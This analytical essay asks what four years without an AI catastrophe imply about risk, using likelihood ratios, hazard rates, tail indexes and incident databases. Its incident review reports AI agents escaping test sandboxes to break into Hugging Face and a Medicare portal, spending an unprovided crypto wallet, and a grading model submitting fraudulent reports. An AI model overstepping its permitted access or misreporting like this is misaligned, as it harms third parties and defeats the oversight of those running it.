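# What a run of years without AI catastrophe can and cannot tell us

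## What does it mean to argue from years without an AI catastrophe?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. In that time no AI system has caused a disaster on the scale that many researchers worry about, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some say the risk was exaggerated, because a billion people have used the technology without disaster. Others say the absence shows nothing, because the dangerous systems did not yet exist. Both are claims about how much we can learn from a *quiet run*, a period in which nobody has observed an event above some stated severity.

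Gyges (2026) gives a recent example of the reassuring argument in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, a newsletter essay of 27 November for readers who have begun to fear that AI will end the world. Gyges counts one big incident, the July breach of the company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, and attributes the absence of others since then to closer supervision, because companies saw what could happen and began to watch their systems. Gyges reasons the same way about hacking. AI became an essential tool for computer security a little over six months before the essay, "and nothing very bad has happened". The essay also makes arguments that don't depend on this record, for instance that people can switch today's AI off because it needs them to supply its electricity and hardware. This section is concerned with the inference from the absence of big incidents since July to the conclusion that supervision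 works.

An academic version of the argument covers sixty years. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) starts from the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. El Louadi found no instance of it by November 2025 and concluded that the absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe". The article's account of what AI can do soon became outdated. Its inference is also weakened by the fact that for nearly all of those sixty years no computer could have begun the process. A firm believer in Good's idea would have expected nothing to happen in 1975 or 1995, so only the last few years count much against the idea.

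Soares and Yudkowsky answer "No" in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They worry about AI smarter than people, which the leading companies are trying to build and which might arrive soon or a decade from now. On that view, the absence of a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release was to be expected. This is a fair defence of their own position, but those years could still be evidence about other positions, since some people feared that criminals or terrorists would do great harm with much weaker systems.

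### Evidence and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement precise. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Mueller, a political scientist, complains in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) that people who give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade have protected themselves, because if humanity survives they can say they were 90 per cent right. Survival would indeed be only weak evidence against their forecast. For someone who starts with even odds between the 10 per cent view and the view that there is no risk, survival through the decade has a probability of 0.9 on the first view and 1 on the second. The likelihood ratio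 is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in favour of no risk, so the probability of the 10 per cent view falls from 50 per cent to about 47. Mueller contrasts the AI forecast with that of Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations who wrote in 1979 that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. That forecast becomes less credible with each decade that passes without a nuclear war.

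Years without a catastrophe support the low-risk view only to the extent that they would be less likely if the high-risk view were true. This test applies to every argument from the absence of catastrophe, including Gyges's.

Suppose the July breach was the only big incident since ChatGPT's release, which makes one in about 44 months. At that rate, four months without another would happen about 91 per cent of the time even if the new supervision had changed nothing. If supervision had made such incidents impossible, four quiet months would have been certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1.1, so the quiet is almost no evidence that supervision helped. But suppose that by the middle of 2026 AI agents had become so capable and so common that a big incident was due every two months on average. Then four quiet months had only a 14 per cent chance without better supervision, and the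 ratio could exceed seven. The strength of the evidence depends on how many incidents there would have been without the new supervision, which we can't learn from the quiet months alone. We also can't tell from them whether any improvement came from supervision or from something else that changed over the same period.

It is also wrong to claim that the absence of a catastrophe shows nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out, in an essay on how people react to new AI models, that a good Bayesian should not be able to predict which way their own opinion will move. If a disaster would raise someone's estimate of danger, the absence of one must lower it, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one. Suppose someone puts 20 per cent on AI being extremely dangerous, thinks a disaster this year has a 2 per cent chance,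 and would go to 90 per cent after one. After a year without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 18.6 per cent. The drop is small, but it would be zero only if they had thought a disaster in that period impossible or would have learned nothing from one.

### Rates that stay put and rates that change

The *hazard rate*, which statisticians write as λ, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If 50 of every 1,000 people who reach their eightieth birthday die before their eighty-first, the hazard rate at that age is about 5 per cent a year, regardless of how many of their generation died before eighty.

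Safety engineers measure safety records over miles or hours of operation as well as years. The general word for the amount of opportunity for harm is *exposure*. The choice of measure matters when someone argues from the safe experience of a billion users. If one person in ten million would try to commit mass murder given the means, a billion users include about a hundred such people. The safe experience of the rest, who ask for things like recipes and help with spreadsheets, is a poor test of what those hundred could do.

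In the simplest model of rare events, the *Poisson process*, events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average is one event per decade, about 37 per cent of decades contain none. After an empty decade, the chance that the next will also be empty is still about 37 per cent, so an event is neither overdue nor less likely than before.

A Poisson process of this kind is *stationary*, meaning that its rules for producing events do not change over time. Many dangers are not stationary. Imagine that the hazard of an AI disaster was 1 per cent in the first year and then doubled annually, to 2, 4 and 8 per cent. The chance of getting through all four years unharmed is about 86 per cent, so one should expect calm. The hazard in the fifth year is 16 per cent, which is more than the chance of disaster in the previous four years combined. Someone who averaged over those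 four years would have put it below 4 per cent. Much of the argument between the two camps is about how the hazard changes over time. Soares and Yudkowsky think it was close to zero for ChatGPT and will jump when AI surpasses people, while Gyges thinks that supervision and better security are pushing it down.

### Frequency, severity and heavy tails

A short record mostly contains information about how often something happens, not how bad it is when it does. Suppose one type of accident occurs ten times a year and kills ten people each time, while a disaster that kills a million people occurs once a century on average. The accidents kill 100 people a year and the disaster averages 10,000. Yet there is a 96 per cent chance that the disaster will not occur in any given four years, and anyone going by that record would worry about the accidents instead.

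A distribution of severities has a *heavy tail* when very large events, though rare, are common enough to dominate the total. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. In a common type of heavy tail the chance that an event exceeds a size x follows a power law:

P(severity > x) ∝ x^(−a)

The power a is the *tail index*, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 2, events that kill more than 10,000 people are a hundredth as common as events that kill more than 1,000. With a = 1 they are a tenth as common, and with a = 0.5 nearly a third. When a = 1, each tenfold increase in size makes events ten times rarer and ten times deadlier, so each increase adds the same amount to the expected number of deaths. The mean is therefore infinite unless something caps the severity, and the same is true when a is below 1. Deaths are capped by the number of people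 alive, but that cap is very high.

### Three claims that people run together

"AI has turned out to be safe" might mean that catastrophes are infrequent, that the expected harm is small, or that the risk is falling. Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would kill 100 million people rose from one in a thousand in 2023 to five in a thousand in 2026. Such disasters would be infrequent throughout, and those four years would almost certainly pass without one. But the risk would have grown fivefold, and the expected toll for 2026 alone would be 500,000 deaths.

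A period without catastrophe is most directly evidence about how often catastrophes happen. Estimating expected harm also requires some idea of how bad the rare event would be, which a record without the event cannot provide. Showing that risk is falling requires comparing an earlier period with a later one, and the earlier period must contain enough events for their absence later to be surprising. Gyges makes claims about all three. The calm since July concerns frequency, the title concerns overall danger, and a section headed "Computers Are Getting Safer" concerns the trend. He also gives a separate reason for the trend, which is that an AI able to find a flaw can also help fix it, and that defenders have more people and money than attackers. If that is right, it would be a better reason for optimism than six months without a disaster.

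War is the natural comparison for these questions because we have two centuries of data on it, its severity is heavy-tailed, and great powers have not fought each other since 1945. Statisticians still dispute what that long quiet period means.

### Where to draw the line

Whether a run of years was free of catastrophe depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and anyone counting catastrophes has to set that threshold first. If the three worst accidents with some technology killed 3, 40 and 600 people, a threshold of 1,000 deaths gives no catastrophes, 500 gives one and 30 gives two. Someone who sees the list first can set the threshold just above 600 and report that nothing has happened, or just below it and report that the warnings came true. Gyges does not say in advance what would count as "big" or "very bad", and then explains why a failed airline software update and a series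 of banking outages do not qualify. Those judgements may well be correct, but a reader cannot tell what would have qualified.

Here, a *catastrophe* is one event, or one linked series of events, that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without AI. This threshold is high enough to leave out ordinary accidents and low enough that an event could cross it without ending civilisation. Anyone who picks a threshold in 2026 already knows the record so far, so it is worth checking whether a conclusion holds at other thresholds.

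California's legislators set a much lower threshold. Their September 2025 law, which AGORA's archive of AI legislation reproduces unofficially as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), concerns the most compute-intensive AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as 100 people, and the Assembly analysis of the amended bill gives it as 50.

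The gap between 50 and 1,000 understates the difference, because California's figure includes the injured. An attack that put 51 people in hospital and killed nobody would exceed its threshold. But the statute covers fewer kinds of events. If flawed medical software caused doctors to give 2,000 patients a fatal dose, the working definition would count that as a catastrophe, but it would not fit anything on California's list. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to the 1,000-death threshold. It counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

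Other proposals set the threshold at around 10 per cent of humanity, roughly 800 million people, but differ on whether those people must be killed or only affected. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about that share of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and their examples include mass unemployment and surveillance. In a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet the tournament's definition.

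When the threshold for a catastrophe is that high, a few years without one carry almost no information. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a catastrophe from any cause a 20 per cent chance by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a proven record on short-range questions, gave it 9 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the probability of four years without a catastrophe was 98.9 per cent on the experts' view and 99.5 per cent on the superforecasters'. The likelihood ratio is about 1.007 in the superforecasters' favour, so the absence of a catastrophe since 2022 tells us very little about which group is right.

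Defining catastrophe by the number of deaths also leaves out one of the outcomes that people fear most. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. They point out that avoiding one of these outcomes does not show that humanity has avoided the others. Disempowerment could happen gradually as institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI, without causing any deaths and even while people prosper.

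## How quiet has the AI record been?

The years since ChatGPT's release have passed without very large AI disasters, but smaller harms have been common. AI agents have broken into computer systems that nobody told them to attack, criminals have used AI to defraud people, and families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots. Whether the record also includes a catastrophe depends mostly on how one counts deaths in war.

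### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors sort the reports into numbered incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 and groups them by theme. Scams and impersonation form the largest group, with 27, followed by political influence operations (25), invented citations and similar errors in formal documents (19), and mishaps with robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems (18). The incidents vary widely in severity. One concerns a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona, and another concerns a deadly military strike on a school.

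The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles a much larger collection from news articles. It held about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier. The collection was therefore growing by nearly 30 entries a day, while the AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day over the summer. Part of the gap exists because the OECD also counts hazards, which are events that could have led to harm but did not. One recent entry is a Dutch company's lawsuit over the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Each entry has an AI-generated summary and a stated reason for its label, as in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026).

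Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grade incidents from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting their own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models classify the reports because there are too many for people to read carefully. The version of 10 June 2026 covers 1,498 incidents. Because the two projects share their reports, a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

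### Why a rising count is hard to read

The counts are going up. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. But the number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

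If AI use triples and the share of incidents that people record doubles, the number of recorded incidents rises sixfold, even if each use is as dangerous as before. If each use became half as dangerous, the number would still triple.

The share of incidents that people record depends heavily on where editors look. The AI Incident Database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, by the numbering in Atherton's 2025 roundup, and 108 in the following three months, according to his February 2026 roundup. The jump to 148 in the summer of 2026 partly reflects how Atherton searched. He noticed fake election videos in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press, which produced a cluster of entries, and he warns against reading such clusters as rates of harm. The summer batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 but omits a breach of an Australian government website that happened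 in June, which the database added later as number 1707. Figures for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out.

The OECD partly corrects for media attention by measuring incidents as a share of all news about AI. That share has fallen, but that could be just because newspapers write more about AI companies' stock prices.

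A better denominator is the amount of use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper on insuring businesses against harm from AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues construct indexes of incidents and of use in order to compare them. They count the maturing of the technology as good news for insurers, and a rough calculation supports this. They report that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Even if recorded incidents grew by another 50 per cent that year, incidents per dollar would still have fallen by more than 60 per cent.

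This is encouraging but weak evidence. Scams and fake images make up a large part of the database, and individuals can produce them with cheap or free tools, so business spending is a poor measure of exposure to them. Total harm can also grow while the rate per use falls, if use grows faster than the rate falls.

### The gravest events so far

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, inside what it called a tightly controlled environment. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them with the test. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that the models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed,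 according to Fortune (2026).

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds that the agent got into four accounts at four other online services.

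Three weeks before that attack, on 19 June, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, read parts of the portal's program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a similar assurance but added "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

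After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its models had acted without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by the middle of October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent some of the money. OpenAI classed two of the four newest cases as critical, including the hospital data download. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that none of the cases the company had yet to disclose was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

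Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has had similar problems. It disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April 2026, CTech reported. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which models went beyond the permitted targets 19 times, coincidentally the same number as OpenAI's published cases. OpenAI says its own model was responsible for two of these, and AAP, an Australian news agency, attributes the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

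In all these cases the models did something their developers had not wanted, but people have also misused AI deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign carried out largely by AI, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Rankiteo's *Incident Score*, a summary from a cyber-risk ratings vendor, lists independent confirmation of the Chinese link as still pending. Spying does harm through the theft of information, which death tolls and property damage figures don't measure well.

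Chatbots allegedly contributed to most of the deaths in the record. Trout and colleagues cite wrongful-death suits from 2025 and 2026. Atherton's list of incidents includes the suicide of a web developer in Montreal after conversations with ChatGPT, a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan, and a killing in Maine by someone whose delusions reportedly involved the chatbot. Each case involves one death or a few. It is hard to establish the chatbot's part in such cases, because one would need to know what the person would have done without it.

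### Has anything crossed a threshold?

None of these events involved anywhere near 1,000 deaths. California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is much lower, but it applies only to the most compute-intensive models and to the kinds of conduct that Senate Bill 53 lists.

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches come close to the conduct on that list, because in both, an AI agent broke into outside computers without a person directing it to. But there is no sign that either breach injured anyone or did damage on the scale of $1 billion. Fraud has cost more, but one of the larger sums in Atherton's list is the $75 million that scam networks took with the reported help of an AI-powered platform. That is less than a tenth of California's figure, and it covers many separate frauds.

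The third incident in the database concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Each crash killed far more than 50 people, but the software followed fixed rules, unlike the models that the California law covers, and many people would not call it AI. If it does count as AI, then AI had already contributed to disasters of that size before ChatGPT existed. Even so, the two crashes together killed well under 1,000 people.

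### Deaths in war and other disputed cases

Military cases are the hardest to classify. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in Iran, and the AI Incident Database records reports that an AI-enabled targeting system was involved. Even a toll above 50 would not by itself meet California's definition. Someone would also have to show that a model of the kind the law covers materially contributed, and an officer's approval of the target might count as meaningful human oversight. The law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

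The 1,000-death threshold has no such exemptions, and the war in Gaza, in which tens of thousands of people have died, is the most serious challenge to the claim that nothing has crossed it. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

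Israel would almost certainly have bombed Gaza without Lavender, so the war as a whole does not meet the working definition of an AI catastrophe. But software may lead to additional strikes if it produces targets faster than analysts can. In a bombing campaign that kills 30,000 people, the threshold would be met if AI caused one death in 30. Lavender could also have reduced deaths if it replaced less accurate methods. To tell whether AI caused a catastrophe in Gaza, we would need to know which strikes depended on Lavender and what the army would have done instead, and outsiders have very little of that information.

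The result also depends on whether a campaign of separate strikes counts as one linked series of events. Almost no single strike could reach 1,000 deaths, but a campaign counted as a whole could, depending on how many of its deaths AI caused.

The same question arises for chatbots. Suppose that one design fault in a popular chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides over several years in many countries. The common cause would be a reason to call these deaths linked, but news outlets would report them as unrelated tragedies, if at all. Hundreds of thousands of people die by suicide every year, so an extra 1,000 would be hard to see in the statistics. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a list of a few dozen known cases cannot rule it out.

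A failure to prevent deaths is easier to classify. One entry from the summer of 2026 concerns Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The disaster killed more than 50,000 people. Some of them might have lived with a better alert, but they would not have been safer without the system, so the failure was not an AI catastrophe by the working definition. The answer would be different if the system had replaced a warning service that worked.

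The record is clearest for accidents, crime and loss of control over an AI system, the dangers that dominate public argument about AI. No known case of any of these has come close to killing 1,000 people. In war, however, AI may already have contributed to that many deaths. Saying that there has been no AI catastrophe therefore means taking a side on cases where the evidence is mostly secret.

### How severe are the recorded harms?

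In the insurance paper, Trout and colleagues are optimistic about a maturing technology, but they also warn that the "upper bound of incident severity appears to be rising", from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. They think AI agents' capability is growing faster than their reliability, so the same kind of mistake can do more damage.

The explanation is plausible, but a rising maximum is weak evidence for it. The worst of many incidents tends to be worse than the worst of a few, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. With a tail index of 1, ten times as many incidents make the typical worst case about ten times as large, even if the distribution of severity stays the same. To show that severity itself is increasing, one would have to show that the worst cases have grown more than the rise in use alone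 would explain.

Their point about concentration doesn't depend on that trend. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at many businesses at once. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

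The MIT grades are the most systematic data on severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed them in September in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. Each incident has separate grades from 0 to 5 for direct, indirect and inferred harm of ten types, such as physical, financial and environmental. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have grade 1 and only ten have grade 5. Grade 1 seems to mean little or no harm, since the 737 MAX crashes have a 1 for malicious content. So most of the recorded incidents cost their victims little or no money directly.

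Environmental harm ranks first on Giudici and colleagues' main index, with a score of 0.461, because almost none of the incidents involved serious environmental damage. The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the severity grades. If every incident had the same grade, the formula would give 0.462, whether that grade was 1 or 5. Environmental harm has the lowest score on their separate measure of how far the grades lean towards the severe end. They suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination, but they also caution that a high score does not indicate greater severity.

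The tail index, which describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, would be more useful. Nobody can calculate it from these grades, because that requires sizes, such as deaths or dollars, and the grades provide only an order. Giudici and colleagues note that the steps between grades can't be assumed to be equal. Two early entries show how unequal they can be: a 2018 accident with a can of bear repellent, which put 24 warehouse workers in hospital, is graded 2 for direct physical harm, while the 737 MAX crashes are graded 4.

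Suppose that 100 incidents have grade 4 or higher and ten of those have grade 5. If losses follow a power law, the tail index is

a = ln(100/10) / ln(c₅/c₄)

where c₄ and c₅ are the smallest losses that qualify for grades 4 and 5. If c₅ is ten times c₄, then a is 1. If it is 100 times c₄, a is 0.5, and if it is about three times c₄, a is 2. The same hundred grades are compatible with all three, and the difference between them decides whether rare giants dominate the expected harm.

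Knowing the cut-offs would solve only part of the problem. Grade 5 is the highest, so a loss that barely qualifies and one a thousand times larger get the same grade. Journalists are also more likely to write about a death than a minor error, which distorts the proportions of severe and minor incidents before any grading begins.

### Incidents that come to light months later

The incidents above are only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. The Medicare breach shows how long that can take. According to Information Age, the agent got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after going back over billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next day, and the news reached Prime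 Minister Albanese's office nine days after the email was sent. He told the public on 24 September.

That was 97 days after the event. In late November, Gyges argued that supervision had improved, on the grounds that no big incident had followed the one in July. That argument relied on about four and a half months of calm. If a new incident took as long to become public as the Medicare breach did, one that happened after 22 August would still have been unknown when Gyges wrote, so only about the first six weeks of silence would count for much as evidence. The Hugging Face attack was also less isolated than it looked in July. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. OpenAI added four of them in mid-October, all from June, and had been unaware of three of those until August or September.

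These delays may now be getting shorter. Forlini reports that OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and much of its training, and has stopped giving models live internet access during either. In the latest of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. The case was public within ten days. This supports Gyges's view that companies are watching more closely. Closer monitoring also means that more incidents will come to light even if they don't become more frequent.

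The public record still depends largely on what companies choose to reveal. After the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, Fortune reported in September. OpenAI later published many such cases voluntarily, so it has a worse public record than a company that never looked for them.

A disaster that killed 1,000 people would not stay hidden like this, so under-reporting weakens the claim that there has been no catastrophe much less than it weakens claims about smaller incidents. But AI's part in such a disaster might stay hidden. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but still wrote on 16 July that it could not tell which model was behind the attack. It found out because OpenAI came forward five days later.

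## How much does a quiet run lower an estimate when the risk is constant?

There has been no known AI catastrophe outside war in the four years since ChatGPT's release. The simplest way to work out how much this should lower an estimate of the risk is to assume a constant hazard rate, the same in 2023 as in 2026. AI has changed far too much for this to be realistic, but the assumption shows how much we could learn from four such years even if nothing else complicated the question.

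### Which rates can four years rule out?

If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of getting through T years without one is

P(no catastrophe in T years) = e^(−λT)

The formula comes from dividing the T years into many short intervals. The chance that an interval passes quietly is 1 minus λ times its length, and the product of these probabilities approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals shrink. At an average of one catastrophe a decade, the chance of four quiet years is 67 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent at one every two years and to under 2 per cent at one a year.

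Statisticians usually exclude a rate if it would give the quiet run less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the rate is 3/T. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit one of their examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, was known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, so the new agent's record was compatible with a risk up to twelve times that of the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made the same point to surgeons, many of whom were reporting operations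 with no deaths or complications.

Four years without a catastrophe give a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53 per cent. The years since ChatGPT's release therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only annual chances above 53 per cent. They are consistent with a rate of one catastrophe a decade. Lowering the limit to 0.01 a year would take 300 quiet years, and lowering it to 0.001 would take 3,000.

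*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent figure means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would have at most a 5 per cent chance. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit. That chance depends on how plausible the various rates were to begin with.

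The limit is an upper bound on the risk, not a best estimate. Using 0.75 a year as a forecast would mean expecting three catastrophes in the next four years because there were none in the last four. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had previously given about 13,000 other babies correct negative results, so the rule of three puts its false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that cautious figure, they calculated a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder. With their best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3 per cent, so the cautious figure had understated her risk.

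### Choosing between two rates

Most people want to know how far to move an estimate they already have, and the likelihood ratio is more useful for this than a limit. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI catastrophes happen at a rate of 0.1 a year (one a decade) or 0.001 a year (one a millennium). The probability of four quiet years is e^(−0.4), or 0.670, at the higher rate and e^(−0.004), or 0.996, at the lower. The likelihood ratio is 0.67, so the odds on the higher rate fall from 1 to 0.67, and its probability falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

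The result is very different for other pairs of rates:

| Rates compared (per year) | Likelihood ratio after four quiet years | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% | Quiet years needed to bring it down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.001 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 3 |
| 0.1 and 0.001 | 0.67 | 40% | 30 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.96 | 49% | 327 |

After four years without an AI catastrophe, anyone who expected one every year should have more or less given up that view. Someone undecided between one a decade and one a millennium should lean slightly towards one a millennium. For someone undecided between one a century and one a millennium, the four years change almost nothing. Yet one a century implies ten times as many deaths as one a millennium if the events are equally severe, and that difference could easily decide how much to spend on prevention.

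### Starting from a range of rates

Few people think that only two rates are possible. The *gamma distribution* is a convenient way to describe belief spread over many rates. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Its average is a/b. Someone with these beliefs behaves roughly as if they had already seen a events in b years.

The advantage of this choice is that updating is easy. Multiplying the weights by e^(−λT), the probability of a quiet run, gives another gamma distribution with b + T in place of b. The average rate therefore changes from

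a/b to a/(b + T)

If x catastrophes had happened, the new average would be (a + x)/(b + T). How far a quiet run moves the average depends on how T compares with b, which measures how much experience the original opinion was worth. Here are four people after four quiet years:

| Prior opinion | a | b | Average rate before | Average rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade, hardly any confidence | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
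| One a decade, some confidence | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| One a decade, high confidence | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| One a millennium, some confidence | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000996 |

The first three people would have given the same yearly rate if asked in 2022. Their estimates now differ by a factor of nearly five, although they have seen the same evidence and have all updated correctly. The least confident one thought the rate was probably close to zero but might be very high, and the quiet years have made the very high rates implausible. The most confident one had little doubt the rate was near 0.1, and at that rate four quiet years are unsurprising. So two people can disagree about how reassuring the years since 2022 have been without either of them reasoning badly.

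The contrast agent example shows how much a prior can matter. Winkler and colleagues imagine a doctor who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15 per cent, and is 95 per cent sure that the risk is below 0.75 per cent. That opinion counts as much as data from about 28 patients, so 167 patients without a reaction easily outweigh it. The doctor's average estimate drops to 0.022 per cent, and the 95 per cent upper limit is 0.11 per cent instead of 1.8 per cent.

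They also tried priors that statisticians use to express ignorance. These priors give nearly the same answer when there is plenty of data, but not when there are zero events. For the 167 patients, the upper limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8 per cent, depending on the prior. For only ten patients, it could be as high as 24 per cent. They concluded that people should state what they know instead of looking for a neutral prior. If each year counts as one observation, four years of AI provide even less data than ten patients.

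### Laplace's rule of succession

The most popular neutral starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which is more than two centuries old. It assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening at every opportunity, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. If the event has happened r times in n opportunities, the estimated chance that it will happen at the next one is (r + 1)/(n + 2), as in Understanding Uncertainty's *Laplace's law of succession*. Laplace applied the rule to the sun, which had risen every day for 5,000 years, and got odds of about 1,826,251 to 1 that it would rise the next day, according to the LessWrong article *Laplace's Rule of Succession*. After four years without an AI catastrophe, the rule gives a chance of 1/6, or about 17 per cent, that one will happen in the fifth year.

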